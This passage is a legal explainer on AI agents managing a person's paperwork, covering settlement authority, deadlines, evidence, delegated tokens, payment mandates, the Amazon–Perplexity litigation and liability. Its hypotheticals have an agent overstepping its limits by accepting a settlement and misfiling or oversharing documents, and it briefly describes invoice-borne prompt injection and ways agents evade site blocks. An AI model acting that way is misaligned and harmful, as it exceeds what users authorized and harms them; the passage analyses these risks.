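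Accepting a settlement is worse, because it can end the claim. Lawyers' professional rules leave the decision to settle to the client, and in most states hiring a lawyer doesn't by itself authorize the lawyer to accept an offer. It would be odd if a vaguer instruction to a program gave it more power, so Ruth's request to keep up with her paperwork almost certainly gives the agent no actual authority to settle.

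But the insurer sees only an acceptance from Ruth's address. In *Forcelli v. Gelco* (2013), a New York appeals court enforced a $230,000 settlement of a car-accident claim based on an adjuster's email. The court stressed that the adjuster had purposely typed her name at the end, rather than having software add it automatically. In 2021 another New York appeals court rejected that distinction as a needless formality. Under *Forcelli*, Ruth could argue that a message her agent wrote and signed did not reflect her intent. Under the 2021 decision, she would need to show that she never meant to send the message at all, which is harder because she gave the agent permission to send mail.

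Insurers usually require a signed release before they pay, so she may discover the mistake in time. But if the emails already formed a binding contract, the release is only a step in carrying it out.

### Missed deadlines and deleted evidence

If an agent accurately summarizes a letter as "update from the insurer", Ruth may still miss the deadline in the letter's last paragraph. If the other driver sues her in federal court, she normally has 21 days after formal service to answer, and the court can enter judgment against her if she doesn't. Her own right to sue also expires, in many states after two or three years, and talks with an insurer don't usually pause that period.

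Courts can excuse some late filings, but nobody should rely on this. In *Pincay v. Andrews* (2004), a law firm left its calendar to a paralegal, who misread the rule and allowed 60 days for an appeal instead of 30. The Ninth Circuit upheld the trial judge's decision to excuse the error but indicated that it would also have upheld a refusal. A client who missed a deadline because she left her calendar to software would have to ask the court for the same leniency.

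Tidying a mailbox can also delete evidence that the user has a legal duty to keep. Anyone who reasonably expects a lawsuit must keep evidence relevant to it, and this duty usually begins before anyone files a complaint. If a party loses electronic evidence because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and the evidence can't be replaced, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the court order measures to cure the harm to the other side. The harshest penalties, such as dismissing the case or telling jurors to assume that the evidence was unfavorable, require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

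An agent's accidental deletion is therefore unlikely to end Ruth's claim by itself. The loss would look much worse if she knew about the duty and left automatic deletion running.

An agent's records may also be evidence. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that a federal judge treated the prompts an expert's team used to select documents for her as part of the basis for her opinions, but nobody had kept a complete set of them. Ruth should keep her agent's conversations about the accident even if she expects a court to protect them. The Texas judge could sort protected chats from unprotected ones only because the plaintiff still had them.

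### Practicing law without a license

Every state reserves the practice of law to licensed lawyers, though states define it differently. Its core is applying the law to another person's situation or representing that person. People may act for themselves, so Ruth can write to the insurer with any software. If she uses the agent to argue her mother Helen's dispute with a landlord, she risks practicing law without a license herself.

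The company that sells the agent faces more legal risk. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that the seller of a website for preparing bankruptcy papers had practiced law without a license, because the software chose which legal exemptions the customer should claim. In 1999, after a court banned a program for writing wills and contracts, the Texas legislature took the opposite approach and exempted software that clearly tells users it is no substitute for a lawyer. Under either approach, an agent can fairly safely explain a letter, but it can't safely tell Ruth which legal theory to plead or introduce itself to the insurer as her legal representative.

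Other professional rules don't reach Ruth or her agent at all:

| Duty | Who owes it |
|---|---|
| Keep clients' information confidential | Lawyers, who must also supervise their staff and tools |
| Tell the sender about a misdirected document | Lawyers |
| Not contact an opponent who has a lawyer, except through that lawyer | Lawyers |
| Return, set aside or destroy privileged material disclosed in a lawsuit, once the sender claims it | Any party who received it |
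| Obey a protective order | Anyone the order binds |
| Keep relevant evidence | Anyone who expects to be a party to a lawsuit |
| Meet court deadlines and follow court rules on AI | Every party, with or without a lawyer |
| Not practice law without a license | Everyone else |

In *Assini*, Fischer protected the defendant's prompts, then told him that the state's rules on AI applied to him and that he could face sanctions for breaking them. Curl and Kshirsagar point out that the American Bar Association's guidance on software addresses only what lawyers do, although Heppner, a client, lost his privilege through his own use of AI. They want the bar to require lawyers to advise clients about AI tools.

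### Three messages in one inbox

Suppose Ruth tells her agent to clear her inbox. It finds an offer from the insurer's adjuster to settle for $12,000, open for 14 days. It finds a letter in which the insurer's lawyer advises the insurer that the claim could be worth $30,000, which the lawyer sent to Ruth by mistake. The third message is a notice from the same lawyer telling her to preserve documents about the accident. (The amounts are illustrative.)

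The agent should deal with the preservation notice first, because it affects everything else in the mailbox. It should immediately stop deleting anything, including through any automatic deletion it controls, and keep its own logs. It should then tell Ruth and suggest she send the notice to her lawyer. Ruth's obligation comes from the legal duty to keep evidence, which probably began when she started seeking compensation. The notice is only a letter, and its demands may go beyond what the law requires, so the agent shouldn't reply that Ruth agrees to all of them.

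The agent should stop reading the misdirected letter as soon as it sees that the letter is legal advice meant for the insurer, and should not summarize or forward it. Deleting the letter would be risky because of the preservation notice, so the agent should move it to a restricted folder and tell Ruth only who sent it, when, and that it appears to be privileged. She should report that much to her lawyer, who must promptly notify the sender. In some states the lawyer must also stop reading such a document. Sending the lawyer a copy could lead to the lawyer's removal from the case. In *Rico v. Mitsubishi* (2007), California's Supreme Court upheld the removal of lawyers who had used an opponent's confidential notes.

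The professional rule wouldn't bind Ruth if she had no lawyer, and the duty to return or set aside privileged material arises only in a lawsuit, after the sender claims privilege. But a court could still punish her for exploiting the letter, and telling the sender is the safest way to avoid that.

The settlement offer is the only one of the three messages with a deadline. The agent should work out the exact expiry date from the letter, tell Ruth the same day and remind her well before it passes. It should also suggest that her lawyer see the offer immediately. It must not accept, because the decision is Ruth's. It shouldn't bargain either, because under ordinary contract law a counteroffer usually ends the original offer, so a reply asking for $15,000 could cost her the $12,000. If she doesn't answer in time, the agent should let the offer lapse, since accepting it might bind her and silence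 generally doesn't.

It should also check whether the document is a formal offer of judgment, which a defendant can make in a federal lawsuit under Rule 68. Ruth would have 14 days to accept, which is another reason to get the document to her lawyer quickly. If she refused and then won no more than the offer at trial, she would have to pay the costs the other side ran up after making it.

Ruth may well ask the agent whether $12,000 is a fair price. If it has already read the letter in which the insurer's lawyer values the claim at $30,000, it shouldn't let that figure influence its answer. A person would find this almost impossible, but an agent can start a fresh session without the letter, provided its maker has built it so that the new session can't open the restricted folder.

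## How an agent can prove its authority, and whether an institution must accept it

Ruth's hospital, her bank and the insurer would find her agent easier to deal with if it could show whose agent it is and what she has allowed it to do. Unlike a password, which shows neither, a delegated token can show much of both, but only the institution that holds the account can issue one, and it may prefer not to.

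### One token, from consent to revocation

Most delegated tokens follow a standard called OAuth, which also underlies the SMART on FHIR connection to Ruth's hospital. Suppose her bank offers a similar connection for payments, and she wants her agent to pay the physiotherapist. (The bank's offer and the figures are illustrative.)

The agent's maker first registers the software with the bank. As with the hospital's connection, Ruth then logs in on the bank's own page, completes any second check and approves the permissions the agent has requested, known as scopes. The bank sends a one-time code through her browser, and the agent exchanges it for a token. A thief who copied the code would gain little, because the agent created a secret beforehand and sent the bank only a scrambled version, and the bank gives the token only to software that can produce the original.

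In a common design, the token contains its scopes, its expiry time, which is often within the hour, and the bank's digital signature, which nobody can forge. The bank usually also issues a refresh token, a longer-lived credential used to renew the first token.

To pay the physiotherapist, the agent attaches the token to its request. The bank checks the signature, the expiry time and the scope, then logs which software acted, on whose account and when. An ordinary token works for anyone who holds it, so a hacker who copies it can use it until it expires. Stricter systems tie the token to a secret key that stays with the agent, and the agent must prove with each request that it has the key.

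Ruth ends the arrangement by removing the agent from the bank's list of connected apps. The refresh token should stop working immediately, but the current token may not, because some servers check only its signature and expiry time. If it had ten minutes left, the agent could still send money during that time. A bank should therefore check whether the customer has revoked the token before sending a payment. Removing the agent on the bank's own page also very likely counts as notice to the bank under Regulation E.

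### Naming the agent and the act

A basic token may say only "payments" and leave the rest to trust. Two extensions to OAuth make it more informative.

A 2020 standard for exchanging tokens lets one token name both the user, Ruth, and the agent acting for her, which is listed in an "actor" field. If her agent passes the job to a specialist bill-paying agent, the new token can name the specialist as the current actor and keep the first agent's name as an earlier one. Under the standard, the bank considers only Ruth and the current actor when it decides whether to allow a request, and earlier names are just a record. The token can show the bank that Ruth's agent brought in another agent, but not whether she agreed to that.

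A 2023 standard replaces one-word scopes with structured permissions. The bank could issue a token for a single payment of $180 to the physiotherapist's account, or for monthly payments of up to $200 each to that account. A hospital could permit access only to laboratory results since the accident. Both sides have to agree on the fields in advance, which is one reason patient portals still mostly offer broad categories.

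| | Shared password | Delegated token |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do | Almost anything Ruth can do | What the scopes allow |
| Second identity check | The agent needs Ruth's codes | Ruth completes it herself |
| Whom the log names | Ruth | The agent, and Ruth too |
| When access ends | When Ruth changes the password | At expiry, or when she revokes it |
| Effect of withdrawing access | Locks out everyone who uses the password | Stops only this agent |
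| What a thief gains | The account, unless a second check stops the thief | The scopes until expiry, or nothing without the agent's key |

The institution decides how much access a token gives an agent. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that checked the identity of people applying for a consumer credit product. The systems that managed access were designed for human employees with job descriptions, so the agents ended up with software accounts that had far more access than any one task required. Reviewers later found permissions that no role justified. This is one team's account of a lender's own agents, but a bank could easily repeat the mistake with customers' agents by offering a single scope for all payments.

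The same team found that its logs recorded what the agents did but didn't connect those actions to the applicants' cases. Ruth's bank could have a similar problem in a dispute, because the agent's maker holds the conversation that led to the payment. If the bank and the maker recorded the same reference number for each task, an investigator could match the payment to the conversation.

### Who vouches for the agent

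Registering every agent with every hospital and bank would be slow. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes a more portable system of three linked credentials. One identifies the user, and another describes the agent, including its capabilities and limits. The third, a delegation token, connects them and states what the user has authorized. The paper also suggests translating plain-language instructions into structured permissions that people can review and computers can enforce.

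Standards bodies had started work on this problem by early 2026. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI* in October 2025. The paper concluded that existing standards work reasonably well for an agent inside one organization, but much less well for agents that cross between organizations, act while the user is away or delegate to other agents. Ruth's agent may do all three. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on a proposed project to demonstrate how to identify and authorize agents, mainly those that organizations run themselves.

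Nine months later, Blycha and colleagues still described the available tools as "in flux". They listed OAuth 2.1, a consolidated version of the standard, alongside SPIFFE, which identifies running programs, and Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which manages agents within businesses. None of these yet gives Ruth's agent a credential that it could expect any hospital or bank to accept.

### Signed payment mandates

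Payment companies have gone further, because they need evidence of what a customer agreed to buy. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It uses mandates, which are cryptographically signed records of what the user has allowed the agent to do. The signature makes any later change to the record detectable.

If Clara is present when her agent finds a flight, she signs a cart mandate for that exact ticket and price. If she expects to be asleep, she signs an intent mandate beforehand, which might permit one flight to Ruth's city, on certain dates, for less than 600 euros. The card network and the bank learn from a separate payment mandate that an agent was involved and whether Clara was present. If the bank could read Clara's limits, it could reject a payment of 640 euros, or at least ask her about it. But a mandate doesn't remove Europe's requirement for strong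 customer authentication, so Clara may still have to approve the payment on her phone.

AP2 had many announced partners but little demonstrated use in its first months. In *SoK*, a review of agent payment security, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found no widely adopted reference implementation as of early 2026. They judged the Machine Payments Protocol, from the payments company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo, the most mature of those they assessed. It mainly lets software pay for online services, so it would be of little use to Clara.

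Visa and Mastercard are building on their existing card networks. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, an approved agent signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against a public key. The signature is valid only briefly and only on that site, so a thief can't reuse it elsewhere. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, replaces the card number with a token registered to a particular agent. Both schemes help a shop distinguish a known agent from an anonymous bot, but the shop can still refuse the agent.

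### What a valid token cannot show

Suppose the physiotherapist's office sends the same $180 bill twice, and Ruth's agent pays both. Each payment goes to the right account and is within the limit, so the bank sees nothing wrong. The token shows that Ruth permitted payments of this kind, but not that she meant to pay twice for one appointment.

A signed mandate narrows the gap because it records more of what the user wanted. However, the agent may itself turn "book a flight under 600 euros" into a formal mandate. If it enters the wrong week and Clara signs without checking, the signed mandate is strong evidence of an instruction she never meant to give. More detailed mandates would catch more errors, but people are also less likely to read them.

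Prompt injection can cause a fraudulent payment even when the token is genuine and the agent's signature is valid. For example, hidden text in an invoice might trick the agent into paying a criminal. Mao and colleagues warn that a failure in the model's reasoning can pass into the payment system because the later checks weren't designed to detect it. Limiting the token to the physiotherapist's account, instead of authorizing "payments" in general, would stop this payment.

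A token also does not prove that the person who approved the agent's access had the right to do so. If Ruth uses her mother Helen's password to approve access to Helen's records, the hospital will issue a valid token in Helen's name, though Helen may know nothing about it.

An institution can reasonably treat a good token as strong evidence about which software acted and what it was allowed to do. It's much weaker evidence about what the user wanted, so a bank shouldn't reject a dispute just because the token was valid.

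### Amazon's case against Perplexity

If an institution offers no suitable token or forbids agents, the user might let the agent log in as her anyway. The leading American case on this practice is about shopping, but its reasoning could apply to a bank or a patient portal.

The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. Comet keeps login details on the user's computer and can use them to buy things on Amazon, according to Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorize Perplexity's AI products in the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to add a label to Comet's requests that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant.

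Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff*, 2025). Its main claim was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law that carries criminal penalties and also lets victims sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or exceeded the access it had, and thereby obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon also made a parallel claim under California law.

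In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's protected systems and required the company to delete customer data the agent had collected there, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Chesney distinguished the user's consent from the site's authorization and reasoned that Perplexity had lost any right of access when Amazon withdrew permission, according to Harvard's JOLT Digest. Within days, the Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

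On August 4, the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to rule on how the CFAA applies to agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The decision depended on how Comet works. Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026) explains that the Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

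The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They held that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The user was therefore accessing Amazon, and Perplexity probably wasn't. The California claim failed for the same reason.

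The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favor. They worried that Amazon's reading might turn ordinary people into criminals for using an AI browser.

Amazon asked for a rehearing, but the court left its ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint. The company now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of falsely telling the appeals court that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The August ruling assumed there was no such contact, so proof of it would undermine the ruling. The case is back in the district court, which has not reached a final judgment.

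### If the user says yes and the site says no

The Ninth Circuit found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, so it didn't decide whether a user's permission is enough to authorize access when a site objects.

*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the older decision on which Chesney relied, comes closer to an answer. Power ran a website that gathered people's social media accounts in one place, and it entered Facebook with its users' permission. Facebook told Power to stop and blocked its internet addresses, but Power switched to new ones. The Ninth Circuit held that Power acted without authorization after Facebook's letter, even though its users still agreed. It compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The friend's permission doesn't oblige the bank to let that person in. But the court also said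 that breaking a website's terms doesn't by itself violate the CFAA.

*Power Ventures* is still good law, and it matters most for agents that run in the cloud. When Ruth connects one of OpenAI's Dots to her bank, OpenAI's cloud computer contacts the bank directly. If the bank has told OpenAI to stop, as several banks may have done when they blocked outside agents in October, OpenAI's position looks much closer to Power's than to Perplexity's. Ropes & Gray similarly warns that the result may differ if the agent itself contacts the site's servers.

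OpenAI could reasonably reply that a cloud computer Ruth directs is arguably her tool too. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman mentions a copyright case about video recorders that the cable company Cablevision ran remotely. The court held that the customers who pressed the button, not the company, had made the recordings. But Goldman also cites a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped brokers buy up tickets. As he understands the facts, RMG also passed its customers' requests through many internet addresses to make them harder to block. Access becomes harder to attribute to users alone as a company does more to get their agents past a block.

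Ruth herself probably isn't committing a crime by using an agent in her own account. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not exceed his authorized access by searching, for an improper purpose, a database he was entitled to use. Using a forbidden tool in an account she is allowed to use seems similar. Her position would be weaker if the bank had disabled her login and the agent found another way in.

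Ruth can still break her contract with the bank by letting a program use her account. The Ninth Circuit added in a footnote that Amazon may regulate access through its terms for users, and a company that loses under the CFAA can still win a claim for breach of contract. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held that collecting public profiles was not access "without authorization". The trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction. A bank is unlikely to sue Ruth for using a program to pay her physiotherapist, but it might well close her account.

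### The user's choice and the site's terms

The argument for users starts with Ruth, who is already entitled to use her account. Websites don't usually choose her browser, her password manager or the software that reads a page aloud to a blind customer, and an agent can be seen as another such tool. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Safari filling in an address at checkout. The Ninth Circuit didn't adopt the comparison, but it said that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports.

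Users also have reason to suspect a site's motives. Amazon complains that Meta's agent, Muse, bypasses the personalized parts of Amazon's pages. That may give some customers worse recommendations, but it also makes it harder for Amazon to steer them toward what it wants to sell.

Sites reply that they have to deal with the consequences of agents' actions. In its request for a rehearing, quoted by MLex (2026), Amazon argued that website owners are "entitled, and best positioned, to guard against" rogue actions by agents in their systems. This argument is stronger for a bank than for a shop, because a bank may have to refund a stolen payment. Amazon also compares agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. This comparison is less convincing, because a delivery app runs its own marketplace, while Ruth's agent is trying to use her existing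 account.

Goldman finds no easy answer to whether sites should be able to enforce bans on agents. If every site could, people would have to check each service's terms before doing ordinary things online. But site owners need the power to keep out attackers, even though they will claim more power than they need.

A site's demand that agents identify themselves should be judged separately from a demand that they stay away. The case for identification is strong because it is little trouble for the user and lets the site investigate mistakes. Amazon complained that both Comet and Muse failed to identify themselves. But an agent that identifies itself is also easier to block, while a disguised competitor may get through. Agent makers will have little incentive to identify their agents unless institutions must admit identified agents on fair terms. The information-blocking rules go some way toward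 requiring this of hospitals. Shops have no similar duty, and the open-banking rule that might have created one for banks is on hold.

### When the agent meets a block

Whoever wins the lawsuit, an agent that meets a clear block should stop. Constantin reports that when Muse users tried to shop on Amazon in September, they saw a pop-up saying that continued access by an "unauthorized AI agent" violated the Conditions of Use. An agent that sees such a message knows the site objects, so it shouldn't pretend to be an ordinary browser, switch internet addresses or solve a puzzle meant to keep software out. Power's change of addresses shows how bad such evasion can look in court, and it could also lead to Ruth losing access to an account she needs.

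The agent should tell her what the message said and look for a permitted way to finish the task, such as a token-based connection. If there isn't one, it can prepare the payment details for her to enter herself.

Some obstacles that look like blocks still allow the agent to continue. A login code sent to Ruth's phone is meant for her, so the agent should ask her to complete that step. If an institution limits requests per minute, the agent should slow down.

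Written terms are harder to apply when the site hasn't blocked anything. Amazon's conditions prohibit "any use of data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools", which clearly covers copying the whole catalog but may not cover ordering one knee brace. If the terms plainly ban agents, the agent shouldn't log in with Ruth's password and should tell her why. If they are unclear, it can tell her about the risk to her account, let her decide, and identify itself honestly to the site.

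A hospital's block may be unlawful, but the agent still shouldn't get around it. Ruth or Helen can complain to HHS. Helen's blood-pressure tablets will run out long before HHS replies, so the agent should also tell Ruth the same day that her mother needs to call the pharmacy.

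## Who answers for harm under general law

An agent can hold a valid token, respect every block and still do harm that the rules on payment losses don't address. When Ruth's employer asks for proof that she needs time off, her agent attaches a psychiatrist's letter containing her diagnosis, though a one-line note would have been enough. It then accepts $12,000 from the other driver's insurer for a claim worth $30,000. It also files a letter from her own health insurer under "no action needed". In that letter, the insurer refused to pay for a $6,000 operation and gave her 180 days to appeal, and she finds it on day 200. (The figures are illustrative.)

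Ruth could bear these losses herself, or try to recover them from the company that offers the agent, the company that made the model inside it, or the institution the agent dealt with. To recover them, she would usually need a claim under contract law or under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence.

### Blaming the software

None of these parties is likely to avoid liability by arguing that the software acted on its own. Air Canada made a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but the airline's policy didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took the airline to be saying that the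 chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

The decision binds no other court, and a chatbot that answers questions on a company's own website is an easy case. California has since enacted a broader rule. Under AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI can't defend itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't create a new right to sue, and the defendant can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable or someone else's fault.

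It also applies to users. If Ruth's agent emailed her mother's diagnosis to the whole family and Helen sued in California, Ruth couldn't defend herself by saying the agent had acted alone.

### The user

Ruth bears her own losses unless she can make someone else pay for them. The missed appeal is especially costly because, under many employer health plans, a court will usually refuse to hear a claim if the patient hasn't first appealed to the insurer.

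Ruth could also owe money to other people. To win a negligence claim over the family email, Helen would have to show that Ruth owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. In the United States, embarrassment alone often isn't enough.

Blycha and colleagues argue that a defendant needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it comes about. Published incidents already show agents exceeding their instructions, so on their view a defendant can't escape liability by saying that one particular agent was unpredictable. That argument would help Helen, but they are writing about company directors and public officials, who can commission tests and restrict what an agent can reach. A court would probably expect less of Ruth, who has only the settings the company gives her. It might still find her careless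 if she gave the agent Helen's psychiatric notes together with the family's address book and never looked at what it sent.

### The company that offers the agent

Ruth has a contract with this company, but it probably protects the company more than her. Consumer software terms commonly disclaim any promise of accuracy and cap damages at a small sum, such as a year's fees. On a $20 monthly plan, that cap would be $240, while the settlement cost her $18,000. American courts enforce many such caps, though usually not in cases of fraud and often not in cases of gross negligence.

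Clara has more protection because EU consumer law requires a digital service to work as the customer can reasonably expect, and the company can't contract out of this. If the service falls short, she can have it fixed, pay less or end the contract. National law determines whether she can also recover money she lost as a result.

Even without a cap, Ruth would have difficulty suing for negligence. Under the economic loss rule, American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial harm, especially between parties to a contract, because they expect the parties to allocate that risk themselves. Ruth's losses from the bad settlement and the missed appeal are purely financial. The rule has exceptions for professionals. A lawyer who missed the appeal deadline would face a malpractice claim, and Ruth could argue that a company selling an agent to manage people's paperwork has taken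 on a similar duty, though no established rule imposes one.

*Mobley v. Workday* (2024) gives her argument a little support. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and he accuses Workday of discrimination. A federal judge in California let part of his case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had delegated to it their traditional job of screening out applicants. The judge didn't think it mattered that software did the screening.

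Under that theory, the agent is the company rather than its program, and a company can owe duties and pay damages. If Ruth delegates her correspondence to a company's cloud service, she can argue that the company has become her agent too and owes her loyalty and care. But the judge was interpreting discrimination statutes that expressly cover an employer's agents, and was deciding only whether the claim could go forward. The company would also reply that it sold Ruth a tool and never agreed to act for her.

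Product liability offers another way to sue. In the United States, a seller can be liable for a defective product without having been careless, but mainly for physical injury or damage to property. Courts also disagree about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue a product claim over her son's suicide, but only as far as it concerned the chatbot app's design rather than the ideas the chatbot expressed. That distinction could help someone whom an agent's action injures, but it doesn't help Ruth recover her $18,000, because her loss is financial.

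### The maker of the model

OpenAI makes both Dots and the models they run on, so Ruth would have one company to sue. If a smaller firm had built her agent on another company's model, she might have no contract with the model's maker. Without one, she would not be bound by a liability cap in the maker's terms, but she would have to persuade a court that the maker owed her a duty of care.

The model's maker will point out that it didn't write the smaller firm's instructions, connect the mailbox or decide when the agent should ask permission. American product law generally protects the maker of a sound component if someone else builds it into a defective product. Ruth would have a better case if the model itself had a defect, such as a known tendency to claim it had read attachments it hadn't opened.

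A lawsuit California filed on November 16, 2026 may clarify how much care courts expect. Blycha and colleagues report that the state accuses OpenAI of endangering the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, after several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents. Although the allegations concern public safety rather than consumers' paperwork, a ruling on what counts as adequate monitoring could also influence private claims.

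Anthropic has warned investors about claims like these and about uncertainty over when an agent's acts bind its user. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, customers and users could bring claims over the actions of rogue agents and the legal framework is uncertain. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that the uncertainty extends to the company's contractual protections.

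*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the public version also warns that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Such filings are usually cautious, but Anthropic evidently doesn't count on the terms of service it writes to settle who answers for harm.

### Europe's new product rules

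The EU has gone much further than the United States in making software companies liable without fault. Its Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), treats software as a product, whether it runs on a laptop or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. A company that puts its own brand on an agent also counts as a manufacturer, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). If a defective model makes the agent defective, the injured person can sue the model's maker as well, and each company is liable for the whole loss. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative there may also be liable.

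A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. Courts must consider, among other things, its foreseeable uses and its ability to keep learning after release. Suppose Clara's agent enters "none" under current medicines on a prescription form, and the new tablets react with those she already takes and put her in the hospital. She would have to prove the injury, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it.

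The company might argue that a wrong word on a form is information, which the Directive doesn't treat as a product. That argument would be stronger if a chatbot had given Clara bad advice than it is here, where the software itself submitted the form.

Terms of service can't limit or exclude this liability. If a weakness makes the agent defective, a criminal's exploiting it doesn't reduce what the company owes. This rule could cover some prompt injections. The company also remains responsible if it fails to provide needed security updates while it still can, although a user who negligently fails to install an update may recover less.

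But the Directive covers only death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use professionally. If an agent permanently deleted Clara's family photographs, its manufacturer could be liable. If she could download them again for free, she might have no material loss to claim.

The Directive doesn't impose liability for purely financial loss or invasion of privacy alone, so none of Ruth's three losses would qualify even if she lived in France. A leaked diagnosis might qualify if the leak caused a medically recognized psychological illness. Otherwise the victim would need another law, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people claim compensation for financial and emotional damage if a company breaks data-protection rules. The Directive doesn't affect that right.

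### Where the Directive is in force

Member states had to write the Directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and many were far behind. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany, then among the twelve, has since passed its law, which was published on October 27, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). As of December 4, Austria had a ministry draft but no government bill.

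Reed Smith counted France as having a working group but no published draft. An EU directive generally doesn't let one private party sue another until national law implements it. If France was late, Clara would have two weaker alternatives to a clear right to sue the manufacturer. French courts would have to read existing law in line with the Directive as far as possible, and she might have a claim against the French state for the delay.

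The new rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, and OpenAI made Dots available in the European Economic Area on December 2. EU product law normally applies such dates to each individual item, not to a whole product line, but it is hard to identify an individual item when millions of people use a cloud service that changes every few weeks. A substantial modification can also make an old product count as new. OpenAI and an injured user could therefore disagree about which directive applies to Dots.

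National laws will also differ. Reed Smith reports that Germany keeps a defense for companies that prove nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, while Finland excludes it. The defense could matter a great deal for models that fail in ways even their makers did not expect.

### The institution

An institution that supplies its own agent is in much the same position as Air Canada. If an assistant in the hospital's app sent Ruth's diagnosis to her employer, the hospital couldn't blame the assistant. HIPAA doesn't give patients a right to sue, but state law sometimes does. In *Byrne v. Avery Center* (2018), for example, Connecticut's highest court allowed a patient to sue a clinic that had disclosed her records without permission.

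The hospital, bank or insurer usually has no duty to supervise an agent that Ruth chose herself. Her health insurer has probably met its obligations if it sent a proper notice to the right address and explained how to appeal. If her agent misfiled the letter, she can ask for extra time, but she has no general right to it.

The settlement may be different, because the other driver's insurer would be keeping a benefit it got by mistake. Under contract law, a person can sometimes cancel a contract she made because of a basic mistake if the other side had reason to know about it. If Ruth's lawyer demanded $30,000 at noon and an email from Ruth's address accepted $12,000 ten minutes later, the adjuster should probably have called before treating the claim as closed. If the acceptance came after weeks of polite bargaining by the agent, the adjuster would have had little reason to suspect anything.

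### Penalties that miss the agent's maker

Regulators can punish conduct that Ruth can't afford to sue over, but many of their powers apply only to certain organizations and professionals. HHS can fine a hospital or its contractors under HIPAA, a financial regulator can discipline a licensed payment firm, and a state bar can suspend a lawyer. A company whose agent reads Ruth's records, pays her bills and answers her legal mail may not belong to any of these groups. The FTC can still pursue it for deceiving customers if its promises were untrue.

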